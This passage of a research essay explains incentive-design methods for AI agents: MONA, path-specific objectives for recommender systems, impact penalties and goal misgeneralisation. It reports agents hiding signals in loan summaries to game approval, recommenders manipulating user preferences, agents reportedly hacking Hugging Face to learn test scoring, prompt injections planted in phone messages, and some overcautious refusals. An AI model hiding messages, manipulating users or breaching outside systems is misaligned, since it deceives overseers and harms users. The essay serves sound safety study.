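Learned approval is closer to what a designer would have in practice, but the last row is weak evidence about its safety, because an agent that rarely completes the task also has few opportunities to cheat at it. Heath trained the learned-approval agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and he attributes its poor performance to insufficient training.

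### What the overseer may look at

MONA leaves the agent with an incentive to control the approval itself. A chatbot can still gain approval by telling a user what she wants to hear, and a programming agent can write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. *MONA* calls these single-step hacks and recommends other methods for them. The steps must therefore be small enough for the overseer to judge each one accurately.

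The approval can also reopen the route through the future. In a variant of the loan test, the researchers gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let it decide on the loan, and used the result as approval for the summary. The agent could not coordinate with its future self, because a different model made the decision. But a path ran from the summary through the frozen model's decision to the approval, so the agent again learned to hide signals in its summaries, using a tone that led the frozen model to favour Welsh applicants.

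The overseer should therefore judge whether a plan looks good, without seeing how it turns out. This resembles the rule that a baseline must not depend on anything downstream of the agent's action. In the safest version, the overseer predicts how she would finish the task herself and approves an action if it would help her. If she instead runs the whole episode in the real world and rewards each action based on the final result, she recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

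Even a pure prediction can reopen the route. Suppose she asks a prediction market how much reward each loan summary will lead to. The traders may notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, so she approves the summary without knowing why it works.

Designers can also relax MONA by counting rewards a few steps ahead. A follow-up post, *MONA three month later*, describes the fully short-sighted version as approximately reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training chatbots on people's ratings, and the opposite extreme as ordinary reinforcement learning. In Camera Dropbox, agents that looked further ahead were more likely to block the camera, but with noisy approval they needed to look somewhat ahead to complete the task. When blocking the camera took more boxes, and so more steps, the agent could safely look further ahead. Designers can't use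 this relationship to set the limit unless they know how many steps the shortest harmful plan takes.

### The price of short sight

MONA gives up good plans that the overseer does not understand, along with bad ones. The paper's example is a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Experts at first thought the move was a mistake, and an overseer would probably not have approved it.

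The performance loss depends on the quality of the approval. If the approval equals the reward an expert could expect to collect from the next state onwards, MONA does at least as well as the expert, because it picks the best next step assuming the expert will take over afterwards. If the approval comes from an optimal policy, MONA is optimal too. Both results assume perfect optimisation and measure success by the specified reward, which may be wrong. In January 2025, the researchers advised against using MONA for existing systems because they judged the risks too small to justify its drawbacks.

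MONA also does not guarantee that an agent will never carry out a harmful multi-step plan. A language model may have picked up a tendency to carry out such plans before MONA training began. An agent may also complete the first step of one by accident, if that step earns approval for another reason. If the rest of the plan then pays off within a single step, the agent has an incentive to finish it, much as the barging agent takes the short path once the person is in the river.

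## Blocking the route through users' preferences

Designers can copy a reward program and run the copy where the agent can't reach it, but they can't copy a user's preferences, which they see only through what she clicks on. To score a recommender as if it had not changed her preferences, they need a way to work out what she would have clicked on if it hadn't.

### Clicks after inert posts

Carey proposes rewarding the recommender for the clicks a user would give if she had viewed inert posts, which do not change her preferences. Suppose a user clicks on a recipe with probability 0.4 and on an angry political post with probability 0.3. After a week of angry posts, she clicks on the next one with probability 0.6. A recommender that maximises real clicks gets more clicks in the long run by making her angry. Under Carey's objective, an angry post always scores 0.3, because the calculation assumes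 she spent the week viewing inert posts. The recipe scores 0.4, so the recommender shows recipes.

Nobody can observe these hypothetical clicks. Everitt and colleagues had earlier proposed a more practical version, which rewards the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. Farquhar and colleagues treat this as a path-specific objective with a frozen baseline, because the designers train the model once and then stop updating it.

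Like any frozen baseline, the model doesn't account for changes a user makes for her own reasons, such as taking up cycling after moving to a new town. Carey's objective counts this new interest because the user would have developed it even if she had been shown inert posts.

Everitt and colleagues warn that the model must predict what the original user would click on, excluding the effect of earlier posts. Suppose the designers train it on the recommender's own logs and let it use each person's reading history. The model learns that people who have just read a week of angry posts click on the next one with probability 0.6. The recommender can then raise its predicted clicks by showing angry posts for a week, so the incentive returns even though the reward doesn't use real clicks.

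Leaving out the reading history removes that incentive but not the error. If half the political posts in the logs went to people who were already angry, the model predicts 0.45 for everyone. The recommender gains nothing by making a user angry, but it still chooses the angry post over the recipe. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if users saw it on its own.

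### How training can bring the incentive back

A recommender that learns only to predict the next click should have no reason to change its users for later gain. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed that this can depend on the training procedure. They call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it did not exist, and they found that population-based training can reveal hidden incentives. This method trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth, and it usually also randomly changes settings such as the learning rate.

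In one of their tests, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward also depends on its own previous choice.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating in the present step, so an agent that cares only about immediate reward should defect. But always cooperating earns 0 per step, while always defecting earns −0.5. Cooperating therefore resembles giving up a click today to make users more predictable tomorrow, and it counts as a failure in this test.

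Agents trained without selection almost always defected. With selection among a large population, they often learned to cooperate, although each agent's learning rule still used only the immediate reward. Selection compares agents in the situations their own past choices created, so it favours those that gave up immediate reward for more later. Selection had the same effect in a prediction task where a deliberately bad guess about one number made another easier to predict later.

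Even without selection, Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, kept cooperating in 10 of 30 runs. Krueger and colleagues had to start it in a particular way to produce this. Its present choice usually matched its previous one, so it mostly compared the 0 from repeated cooperation with the −0.5 from repeated defection.

Their remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so the benefit of an agent's cooperation goes to whichever agent arrives next. Swapping brought cooperation close to the level without selection in both tests, and no Q-learning agent settled into cooperating. It worked less well with ten agents and selection at every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

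### Simulated readers

Krueger and colleagues then built a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step the simulation draws a user, and more loyal types appear more often. The recommender chooses the top article, and the user clicks according to her interests. Her type's loyalty then grows in proportion to its interest in the top article, and its interest in that topic grows by a fixed amount. If $W_x$ is the list of interests for user type $x$ and $y$ is the topic of the top article, the second update is

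$$W_{x,y} \leftarrow W_{x,y} + 0.003, \qquad W_x \leftarrow \frac{W_x}{\lVert W_x \rVert}$$

The division keeps the sum of the squared interests at 1, so more interest in one topic means less in the others. A user type equally interested in all ten topics starts with an interest of about 0.32 in each. If the site shows it sport 500 times in a row, its interest in sport rises to about 0.95 and its interest in each other topic falls to about 0.10.

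The recommenders were 20 small neural networks. With selection every ten steps, they learned faster and predicted clicks better, but users' interests changed faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster and usually collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps.

Better predictions change these users even without selection, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at the same accuracy. Those trained with selection changed users more above 60 percent accuracy and less below it. This comparison is stronger evidence than the faster change alone that selection exploited the users' malleability. But the researchers built that malleability into the simulation, so the results can't show how strong the effect would be in real readers.

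Context swapping had no significant effect on how much users changed under selection, and without selection it mainly hampered learning. Krueger and colleagues think it is unsuitable for this simulation because the copies of the site diverge, so the best recommendation on one copy may be a poor one on the next.

### The path-specific version

Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in the same simulation. They kept the ten user types, ten article types and 20 environments. They trained for 2,000 steps, with selection every ten steps, and repeated this with 100 random seeds. To save computing time, they had each recommender make ten recommendations per step. They treated users' interests, but not their loyalty, as delicate because they assumed that a site may earn loyalty through good service but should not try to change users' tastes.

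They changed only the score that decides which recommenders to copy. Suppose one recommender has shown its users almost only sport, raising their interest in it from 0.5 to 0.8. Another has shown gardening, and its users' interest in gardening has risen from 0.6 to 0.65. Ordinary selection copies the first recommender because its users now click more. If the score uses the users' starting interests instead, the first recommender gets 0.5 and the second gets 0.6, so selection copies the second.

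This is the frozen baseline. Farquhar and colleagues also tried a state baseline and a policy baseline that used random recommendations as the default. All three kept users' interests closer to their starting point than ordinary selection did. The effects were similar in size, though the policy baseline's was slightly larger. None meaningfully reduced accuracy or increased training time by 15 percent or more. Loyalty changed at about the same rate as before, as intended.

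Interests still drifted because simulated users become more interested in whatever they see, whether or not the recommender has an incentive to change their interests. Even random recommendations caused some drift, partly because of the update rule. Showing every topic equally often adds the same amount to each interest, so after rescaling, a user's strongest interests become weaker relative to the others. The policy baseline therefore scores recommenders against a user whose interests are more even than they were at the start.

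Context swapping initially seemed to work better than it did. Moving to a new environment at every step slowed learning, and users' interests changed little at first because a recommender that predicts badly does not keep showing them the same favourite topics. But the variety also acted as regularisation, keeping the networks from fitting the quirks of one environment too closely. This eventually made them more accurate, so they showed users' favourite topics more often and caused more drift.

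Swapping also left some of the incentive in place, because a recommender returned to each of the 20 environments about 100 times over 2,000 steps.

Low drift is weak evidence that an incentive has gone, as the early result for swapping shows, because a recommender that has learned nothing also causes little drift. The results for the three path-specific baselines are more convincing because accuracy stayed about the same. However, they measure only how far interests moved. Farquhar and colleagues do not score whether users' preferences got better or worse, because they do not know what such a score should reward.

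They could also read each user's interests directly from the simulator, which a real site can't do.

### Inferring preferences from choices

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to estimate preferences from records of what users saw and what they chose. Their method assumes a rule that connects the two. If a user sees a set of equally prominent items $s$, has preferences $u$ and values item $x$ at $x^\top u$, the rule is

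$$P(x \mid s, u) \propto e^{\beta x^\top u}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how consistently she chooses what she values. If $\beta$ is 1 and she values two items at 2 and 1, she picks the first 73 percent of the time. If she later chooses evenly between similar items, the model infers that her preferences have changed.

A neural network reads a user's history and produces a probability distribution over her current preferences. Combining this with the choice rule predicts her next choice:

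$$P(x_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1}, \text{history}) = \sum_{u} P(x_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1}, u)\; P(u \mid \text{history})$$

Training adjusts the network until these predictions match what users really chose. The network never sees a preference directly.

To forecast a new recommender's effect, the method lets the recommender select items for a user and draws a simulated choice from the model. It then adds the items and the choice to her history and repeats. Designers can use this to compare recommenders before deploying them. They can also simulate random recommendations, which Carroll and colleagues use to approximate how preferences would develop without a recommender. Carey cites this work as showing one natural set of assumptions that would let designers infer the hypothetical clicks in his inert-content objective.

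The choice rule is a strong assumption. Someone who picks one of two items 73 percent of the time may value it 1 point more than the other if $\beta = 1$, but only 0.25 points more if $\beta = 4$. Carroll and colleagues found that their estimates held up fairly well under a somewhat mistaken rule, and that worse rules predicted choices less accurately, which could help designers improve the rule. But checking predictions can't distinguish two rules that predict the same choices.

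Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, because only a simulation provides true preferences to compare with the estimates. They used 10,000 ten-step histories, three quarters of them for training. The network estimated preferences almost as well as an exact calculation that used the true model of how preferences change. It also predicted the average effect of random recommendations, although its training data included no users of a purely random recommender. Real preferences probably change in more complicated ways, and learning how they change may require much more data from a wide range of recommenders.

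### Penalising a change and ignoring it

The same paper used these estimates to discourage recommenders from changing users. It treats two developments in a user's preferences as relatively safe: staying as they were at the start, and changing as they would under random recommendations. The training objective adds together three measures of engagement, with equal weight in the experiments:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat r(u_t^{\pi}) + \hat r(u_0) + \hat r(u_t^{\text{rnd}})\big]$$

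The first term scores the items a user chose by the preferences she has after using the recommender $\pi$. The second scores the same items by her starting preferences, and the third by the preferences she would have had under random recommendations. A recommender that makes her love something she would otherwise have disliked does well on the first term and badly on the other two.

Carroll and colleagues designed their simulation to reward manipulation by having users choose more predictably when their preferences moved into certain regions. A recommender trained for long-term engagement drove most users towards one of these regions. A recommender trained only for immediate engagement did the same to a lesser degree.

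| Recommender | Engagement by current preferences | By starting preferences | By preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Immediate, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The penalised recommenders' high sums are unsurprising, since they learned to maximise the sum. The more informative result is that the long-term penalised recommender left users' preferences visibly closer to the two safe developments. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30 percent, which would matter to a company that sells advertising, although Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight.

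These recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. When Carroll and colleagues trained and evaluated recommenders using only the learned model, its estimates still correctly ranked the penalised one higher. But the estimated sum for the unpenalised recommender was 7.17, and the true value was 3.36. Most of the error was in the third term, which the model estimated at 1.48 instead of −1.83. The estimates were therefore less accurate for the unpenalised recommender, which had more need of checking.

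Penalising a change in this way differs from ignoring it. Suppose a user values gardening posts at 3 and political posts at 1, and always picks what she values most. The recommender can first show her provocative posts, which earn it nothing but raise the value she places on political posts to 5. Suppose also that her preferences would not have changed under random recommendations.

| Objective | Leave her alone | Provoke her |
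|---|---|---|
| Ordinary engagement | 3 | 5 |
| Penalised | 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 | 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 |
| Path-specific | 3 | 3 |

The penalised recommender will still provoke her if the gain is large enough. If provocation raised the value of politics to 8, the penalised score would be 8 + 1 + 1 = 10 and the recommender would provoke her. The path-specific score would remain 3, because it depends on what she would pick, and how much she would value it, with her unprovoked preferences. No gain through her preferences can therefore make provocation worthwhile. As with the discussion group, though, the recommender might still provoke her for some other reason.

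The second and third terms of the penalised objective resemble path-specific scores with the frozen and random-policy baselines, but they use the items the user actually picks after the recommender has influenced her. This gives the recommender a reason to keep her picking items that suit the reference preferences, much as an impact measure would. Carroll and colleagues do not want a system that actively tries to keep users from changing, and they acknowledge that a system rewarded only for staying close to starting preferences would do so.

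### Work since 2022

These simulations are now mainly of historical interest. They used small networks and simple invented users. A brief search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no test of a path-specific objective with real users or language models.

Some recent work considers what users can do for themselves. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model people who notice that content is influencing them and consume less of it. They prove that this can prevent or limit unwanted changes in opinion while users still get some value from the site, and illustrate the result with numerical experiments. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* draws on a psychological theory that people return to a baseline opinion some time after a temporary change. If the theory is right, freezing a user's preferences may be more accurate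 than it looks, at least for users who can step away from the site.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a language model that learns what an individual wants could gradually shift those wants in commercially or politically valuable directions. The paper argues for this claim but does not test it. Applying a path-specific objective to such a model would require estimating what the person would have wanted without the conversation. Carroll and colleagues' method infers preferences from choices among a known set of items, but an open-ended conversation provides no such set.

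## Harm that remains when the incentive is gone

An agent with no incentive to change a user's opinions may still change them as a side effect. The proof that a path-specific objective removes the incentive does not rule this out, and it applies only if the designers have drawn the right causal diagram and training has produced an agent that pursues the objective they wrote.

### Damage without a motive

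Farquhar and colleagues describe a user who, given her current world view, is most interested in content that would radicalise her. A recommender that ignores its own effect on her opinions will still show her that content, because she already wants to click on it.

Suppose political views lie on a scale where higher numbers are more extreme. A user clicks with probability 0.6 on a post one step more extreme than her own view, and with probability 0.5 on a post that matches it. Each post moves her view halfway to the one it expresses. The recommender has posts for every position on the scale and shows her one a day.

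A recommender that maximises clicks picks a post one step further out than the user's current view every day. Over ten days, the expected total is six clicks, and her view moves five steps. But moving her view doesn't earn the recommender any more clicks, because her clicks depend only on the distance between the post and her view. So it has no instrumental control incentive on her views. A recommender with a path-specific objective that freezes her views at their present value each day would choose the same posts.

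A different baseline would help. If the designers set it to the views she held when she signed up, the recommender keeps showing her posts one step beyond those views, and she never moves more than one step from them. However, this baseline ignores any change of mind she reaches by herself.

Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable state to a puzzle box that stays shut when someone fumbles with it. But this recommender pushes the state in the same direction every day, because the actions that get clicks also push it that way. They relate the problem to a 2021 argument by Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, who pointed out that an agent may systematically influence a delicate state without any incentive to do so, if the state has mutual information with the agent's utility. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable helps to predict another.

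The same kind of dependence causes trouble when a recommender learns from data how users behave. Suppose posts about a political movement teach readers its slogans and also win their sympathy, and that readers who both know the slogans and sympathise click on the next such post with probability 0.7 instead of 0.3. The designers mark sympathy as delicate, so to score the posts, the recommender must predict the clicks of someone who knows the slogans but does not sympathise. If its data contain nobody like that, two models fit equally well. In the first, sympathy drives the clicks, so the prediction is 0.3. In the second, familiarity with the slogans drives them, so the prediction is 0.7. A recommender that has learned the second model scores the posts as an ordinary click-maximiser would, although the designers have blocked the route through sympathy.

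More data of the same kind would not show which model is right. The designers could block slogans and sympathy together, or run an experiment in which some users learn the slogans from a neutral explainer. Blocking both is easier, but it removes credit for posts that only inform people.

Farquhar and colleagues respond to the general problem by limiting the method to stable states. They think stability may be a reasonable assumption for systems that designers can isolate, such as the program that computes a reward, and for things that already withstand competing pressures, such as political preferences. No number of harmless trials can prove that a state is stable, but one harmful example is enough to show that it isn't. In their simulated recommender, for example, even random recommendations changed users' interests. They add that the earlier designs they generalise, including those meant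 to prevent reward tampering, depend on the same unstated assumption.

The case for isolated programs seems stronger than the case for political preferences. Competing pressures protect a user only if she encounters them, and a recommender that selects most of what she reads also determines which ones reach her.

### Impact incentives

Carey defines the impact incentive to cover effects like these, which may do nothing for the agent. The definition needs a baseline policy $\pi'$, a measure of distance $\delta$ and a threshold $c > 0$. There is an impact incentive on a variable $W$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi$, some setting $\varepsilon$ of the random inputs gives

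$$\delta\big(W_{\pi}(\varepsilon),\, W_{\pi'}(\varepsilon)\big) > c$$

In the political scale example, a baseline policy that shows only posts matching the user's starting view leaves her view unchanged. The optimal policy moves it five steps in ten days, so there is an impact incentive for any threshold below five. The result depends on the baseline. If the designers used the recommender's own policy as the baseline, the distance would be zero and they would find no impact.

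The graphical criterion is that the decision must lie upstream of both the variable and a utility:

$$D \dashrightarrow W \quad \text{and} \quad D \dashrightarrow U$$

The criterion for an impact incentive does not require a path from $W$ to $U$, unlike the criterion for an instrumental control incentive. For the lecturer who earns a bonus for each upload, the diagram therefore allows an impact incentive on attendance but rules out an instrumental control incentive.

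In Carey's proof, if the decision does not affect $W$, then $W$ is the same under every policy and the distance is always zero. If the decision does not affect any utility, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, so not every optimal policy moves $W$ away from the baseline. Conversely, if the decision affects both $W$ and a utility, we can build a model in which the decision is 0 or 1 and both variables copy it. The only optimal policy then chooses 1, so $W$ differs from its value under a baseline that always chooses 0.

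This criterion rules out only the variables that the agent cannot affect at all, because any useful agent's decisions affect its utility. A path-specific objective does not change this, because the posts still affect both the user's real opinions and the hypothetical clicks that the recommender maximises.

### Ignoring an effect and penalising it

An impact measure deals with side effects directly, by subtracting a penalty from the agent's utility:

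$$\mathbb{E}[U] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(W, W')\big]$$

Here $W'$ is the variable's value under the baseline, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Carey notes that this objective produces the smallest possible impact, as measured by $\delta$, for whatever level of utility the agent reaches.

Showing the user posts one step further out on the political scale than her own view gets six clicks in ten days and moves her five steps, for a score of $6 - 5\lambda$. Showing her posts that match her view gets five clicks and does not move her, for a score of 5. Any $\lambda$ above 0.2 therefore makes the recommender avoid shifting her views. The path-specific objective with daily freezing could not do this.

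The penalty also creates a new incentive. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the recommender shows posts that match the user's view. Suppose it also suggests a cooking class, where she makes friends who moderate her views by two steps. She would not have met them under the baseline, so the recommender now incurs a penalty of 0.6. Four days of more extreme posts would return her to her old view and remove the penalty. The designers added the penalty to prevent radicalisation, but here it gives the recommender an incentive to reverse the moderation of her views.

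As Carey warns, the penalty gives the agent an instrumental control incentive here, because it adds an arrow from the user's opinions to the utility, completing a path from the posts through her opinions to the utility. A path-specific objective adds no such arrow. But in this example, a path-specific recommender would still show her the more extreme posts, because they get more clicks, and it would not stop when she reached her old view.

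Carey describes a version of the penalty that compares whole populations, so designers do not need to estimate what each user's opinions would have been under the baseline. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, to compare users' opinions under the agent's policy with those under the baseline. Designers can estimate both distributions by experiment, for example by giving half of the users the baseline. However, this penalty can miss changes in individual users' opinions that leave the overall distribution the same. If half of the users start at −2 and half at +2, and the recommender converts each half to the other's view, the divergence is zero.

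Carey also mentions quantilisation, which limits how far the distribution of the agent's actions may diverge from that of a trusted policy. This restricts what the agent does without requiring anyone to say which effects matter, but it also limits how much the agent can improve on the trusted policy.

Adding a mild penalty to a path-specific objective would bring back some incentive to control opinions. Farquhar and colleagues also suggest using path-specific agents to study side effects. If an agent has no incentive to change a variable, any damage it does to that variable must have another cause.

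### One system, two diagrams

Whether an agent has an instrumental control incentive can also depend on which part of the system the designers call the agent. Carey shows this with an example that he credits to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. It concerns a system trained by Q-learning. In a problem with one decision, the system learns a function

$$q(s, d) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s, d]$$

which predicts the reward $R$ from taking decision $d$ in state $s$. It then takes the decision with the highest prediction.

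The recommender could show neutral posts or inflaming ones, which made users angry. After training, it has a table of two click rates, 0.3 for neutral posts and 0.7 for inflaming ones, and it always shows inflaming posts.

If we model this system as a single agent whose utility is the real clicks, it has an instrumental control incentive on opinions, as before. We can also treat only the last step as the agent. This step looks up the two predicted click rates in a table and picks the larger one, and its utility is the predicted click rate. Restoring users' calm opinions leaves the prediction at 0.7, because the number is already in the table. Opinions are then on no path to the utility, so the agent has no incentive to control them.

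The software, the users and the anger are the same in both diagrams. In the second, the effect on opinions counts as a side effect, but Carey warns that such an influence may still be finely tuned to the system's objective. The table contains 0.7 only because inflammatory posts made users angry during training. A company could use the second diagram to claim that its recommender has no incentive to manipulate anyone, without saying anything false about the software.

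The diagram still shows some sign of the problem. The decision is upstream of both opinions and the predicted clicks, which meets the criterion for an impact incentive. But almost everything a recommender affects meets this criterion, so it gives little warning of harm.

A better response is to decide in a principled way what counts as the agent. Carey points to work by Zachary Kenton and colleagues that starts from the mechanisms behind each variable, the rules that determine its value. In the example, if we changed how users respond, so that inflammatory posts no longer made them angry, and then retrained the system, both the table and the choice of posts would change. This suggests that training and choosing together form an agent that aims at real clicks. Carey cautions that the method is still sensitive to which variables the modeller treats as mechanisms, and thinks it needs more research.

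The example shows that designers who want to use a path-specific objective must change the rewards from which the system learns its table, so that it learns the click rate of users whose opinions the posts have not affected. The entry for inflaming posts would then be 0.3. Changing only the step that picks the larger number would not help.

### Routes that nobody drew

A path-specific objective blocks only the arrows that designers have put in the diagram and chosen to cut. For example, a recommender's designers might block the route through users' opinions without realising that gripping posts keep users awake and that tired users click on almost anything. The recommender would then have the same incentive as before to get clicks by keeping users awake. The proof that the objective is safe would still be valid for the designers' diagram, but that diagram omits the route through lost sleep.

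Farquhar and colleagues list finding the causal graph as one of the obstacles to using their method, because it is unclear how to divide real settings into variables. The graph must also include delicate variables that the agent can't observe, and the routes to those variables must be blocked too. The agent then can't compute its own score, but its designers can if they know the values of the unobserved variables.

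Capable agents may find routes that their designers did not expect. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked an outside company, Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

Language models may be able to help draw the diagrams. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) had language models draw a causal influence diagram of each task before starting it. Given the user's instruction and a list of available actions, the model adds nodes and arrows one at a time, including utility nodes for both helpfulness and safety. A program checks the diagram for loops and disconnected parts, but it can't detect a missing route. The agent reads a written version of the diagram before it acts, and can revise the diagram after each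 new observation.

In one task, a user asks an agent that controls a phone to follow a friend's suggestion in a text message. Both the instruction and the first diagram look harmless. When the agent opens the messages, it finds that they are about a theft. It adds this risk to the diagram and refuses.

Hahm and colleagues measured how much the revisions matter by comparing revised diagrams with a fixed one. The figures below are for agents based on GPT-4o.

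| Test | Harmful or risky tasks refused, fixed diagram | Refused, revised diagram | Cost per action, fixed | Cost per action, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileSafetyBench (phone control) | 37.1% | 80.0% | $0.010 | $0.027 |
| RedCode-Exec (dangerous code) | 46.4% | 46.9% | $0.005 | $0.010 |
| AgentHarm (harmful requests) | 85.2% | 86.9% | $0.005 | $0.011 |

On the phone test's 35 risky tasks, revising the diagram raised the number of refusals from 13 to 28. It also raised the share of harmless tasks that the agent completed from 48.6 to 60.0 percent. It made little difference on the other two tests, because the danger was usually visible in the original request. These results suggest that diagrams drawn in advance miss many of the risks that emerge only as the agent works, which is when a fixed path-specific objective would be least reliable.

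The method also did better than prompts that told the model to consider safety. On the phone test, GPT-4o's refusal rate for risky tasks was 54 percentage points higher than with such a prompt. On the code test, its refusal rate was 46.9 percent, compared with 30.8 percent, although 41.8 percent of the attacks still succeeded. Using diagrams roughly tripled the cost of each action, so some of the improvement may come from extra deliberation rather than the diagrams themselves. For the code test, a smaller model could draw the diagrams at half the cost, with about the same refusal rate.

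The extra caution led some agents to ask for consent before reading text messages even in harmless tasks, and it lowered performance on AgentHarm's benign tasks. Hahm and colleagues defend some of the agents' refusals, since the benign tasks included buying distilled water on the dark web.

An agent that revises its own diagram also gives attackers a way to alter it. In ten further phone tasks, the researchers hid malicious instructions in messages or posts that the agent would read. GPT-4o avoided the attack in one task without diagrams and in seven with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from seven to all ten, Gemini 1.5 Pro improved only from none to one, and Qwen2.5-72B stayed at three. The hidden instructions sometimes caused Gemini and Qwen to add incorrect nodes to their diagrams. All four models date from 2024, so the absolute rates are a poor guide to current systems.

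These experiments used the diagrams as advice and did not change any model's training objective. Using an agent's own diagram to define a path-specific objective would be riskier, because the agent could still use any route it left out. Designers could instead ask a separate model to look for routes, or use a method such as MONA that does not need a list of them. But MONA also rules out useful routes, as does marking every doubtful variable as delicate.

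### From the objective to the trained agent

The incentive theorems are about optimal policies, so they assume an agent that is, as Carey and colleagues put it, "smart enough" to do what helps it attain its goals. Using the theorems to predict behaviour also assumes that we know those goals. Training selects a system that scores well on the training cases, but it may have learned to pursue a different goal that scores equally well on them.

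*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* is mainly about training AI systems to answer questions honestly, but one of its lemmas states this difficulty formally for training in general. Suppose two goals have the same optimal policies in all the circumstances used for training, but in some new circumstances, pursuing the second goal does very badly by the first. If a training method may return any agent that is optimal in training, it may return one that capably pursues the second goal in the new circumstances. The paper calls this goal misgeneralisation.

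In the paper's example, a system learns to label code as correct or incorrect from an engineer's labels. Even if the engineer makes no mistakes during training, the system may learn either to recognise correct code or to predict what the engineer would say. Nobody can tell which it has learned until it is given code with a bug the engineer would miss.

A path-specific objective can fail in the same way. Suppose the designers train a recommender on single visits, which are too short to change anyone's opinions. In every training case, users' actual clicks are then identical to the clicks they would give if their opinions had not been influenced. The objective specifies the uninfluenced clicks, but the recommender may have learned to pursue actual clicks. If so, it will have an incentive to change users' opinions once they use it for months.

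Training can eliminate a rival goal if it includes cases where that goal and the objective favour different choices. In the earlier example, real clicks favoured the discussion group and the path-specific score favoured the podcast. A recommender that pursued real clicks would suggest the group and score badly, and training would change it. But the lemma still applies to any other goal that agrees with the objective throughout training, such as one that ignores changes in opinion that happen within a month and exploits slower ones.

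A robustly capable agent is one that stays optimal for the training objective when circumstances change. The paper also shows that if an evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent gives the answers the evaluator would accept instead of honest ones. By analogy, if the designers' model overstates how much uninfluenced users like celebrity gossip, a capable recommender will learn to show users gossip. A further theorem shows that there is still a risk if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make them elsewhere.

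These results describe what training may produce, but not how probable it is. They also assume that the training method does not favour any one agent among those that do equally well on the training cases. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, though it is hard to know whether they favour the intended goal. The impossibility result covers only methods that judge an agent by its behaviour. The paper suggests that interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of AI systems, might supply another kind of feedback. It reports no experiments, so it is stronger as an argument against relying on the objective alone than as a forecast of how often trained agents will go wrong.

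False beliefs can also cause an agent's intentions to differ from its incentives. Carey assesses incentives in a model of the real environment, but intentions in a model of what the agent believes. If a recommender wrongly believes that its posts can raise its score by changing a user's opinions, it may try to change them even though this wouldn't raise its score. Removing arrows from the designers' diagram therefore rules out this intention only if those arrows are also missing from the agent's model of its objective.

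### Deciding what is delicate

Farquhar and colleagues say that deciding what to treat as delicate is a complicated ethical choice. Designers who use their method don't have to rank people's opinions, but they still have to decide which parts of a person an AI system may change on purpose. The diagram is little help with this, because education and manipulation can both appear in it as a path from the agent's action through a person's beliefs to a reward.

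A language-learning app might earn reward when its users pass tests. If the designers mark everything a learner believes as delicate, the app scores each lesson as if she had learned nothing from it, so it has no incentive to teach her. If they mark nothing as delicate, making her terrified of failing may be the best way for the app to raise her scores. The designers need to let the app change what she knows about irregular verbs but not how she feels about herself, and some lessons will change both.

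In their simulation, Farquhar and colleagues similarly chose to leave users' loyalty open to deliberate influence. A real site can earn loyalty through good service or habit-forming notifications, and both produce the same return visits. Marking loyalty as delicate would remove the site's incentive to encourage habits, but also part of its incentive to provide good service.

The variables that should be marked as delicate may also differ between users of the same system. Someone who asks an AI assistant to help her quit smoking wants it to change her cravings, while someone who asks for a recipe hasn't given it permission to do that. If the designers mark cravings as delicate for everyone, the assistant has no incentive to reduce the first user's cravings. If they leave cravings unmarked, it may have an incentive to increase the second user's.

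## Checking after the event whether the agent caused the harm

Designers who use a path-specific objective must decide before the agent acts which variables are delicate. Another approach is to wait until harm occurs, record what happened, and apply a formal definition of actual cause to decide whether the agent's action caused it. With this approach, nobody has to foresee the route to the harm. For example, if gripping posts keep a user awake and she crashes her car the next morning, investigators can add her lost sleep to the causal model after the crash.

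### Where the but-for test fails

Under the simplest test, which comes from law, an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without the action. By this test, putting the lecture online caused the healthy student to fail but not the ill one.

The but-for test fails when two causes are each sufficient for the harm. Suppose two robots shove a person on the path beside the river at the same moment, each hard enough to knock him in. Let $A$ be 1 if the first robot shoves him, $B$ be 1 if the second does, and $R$ be 1 if he ends up in the river, so that $R = \max(A, B)$. If either robot had not shoved him, the other's shove would still have knocked him in, so by the but-for test neither shove caused his fall. If designers penalised each robot only for harms it caused in this sense, two robots that always shoved together would never incur a penalty.

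### Halpern's modified definition

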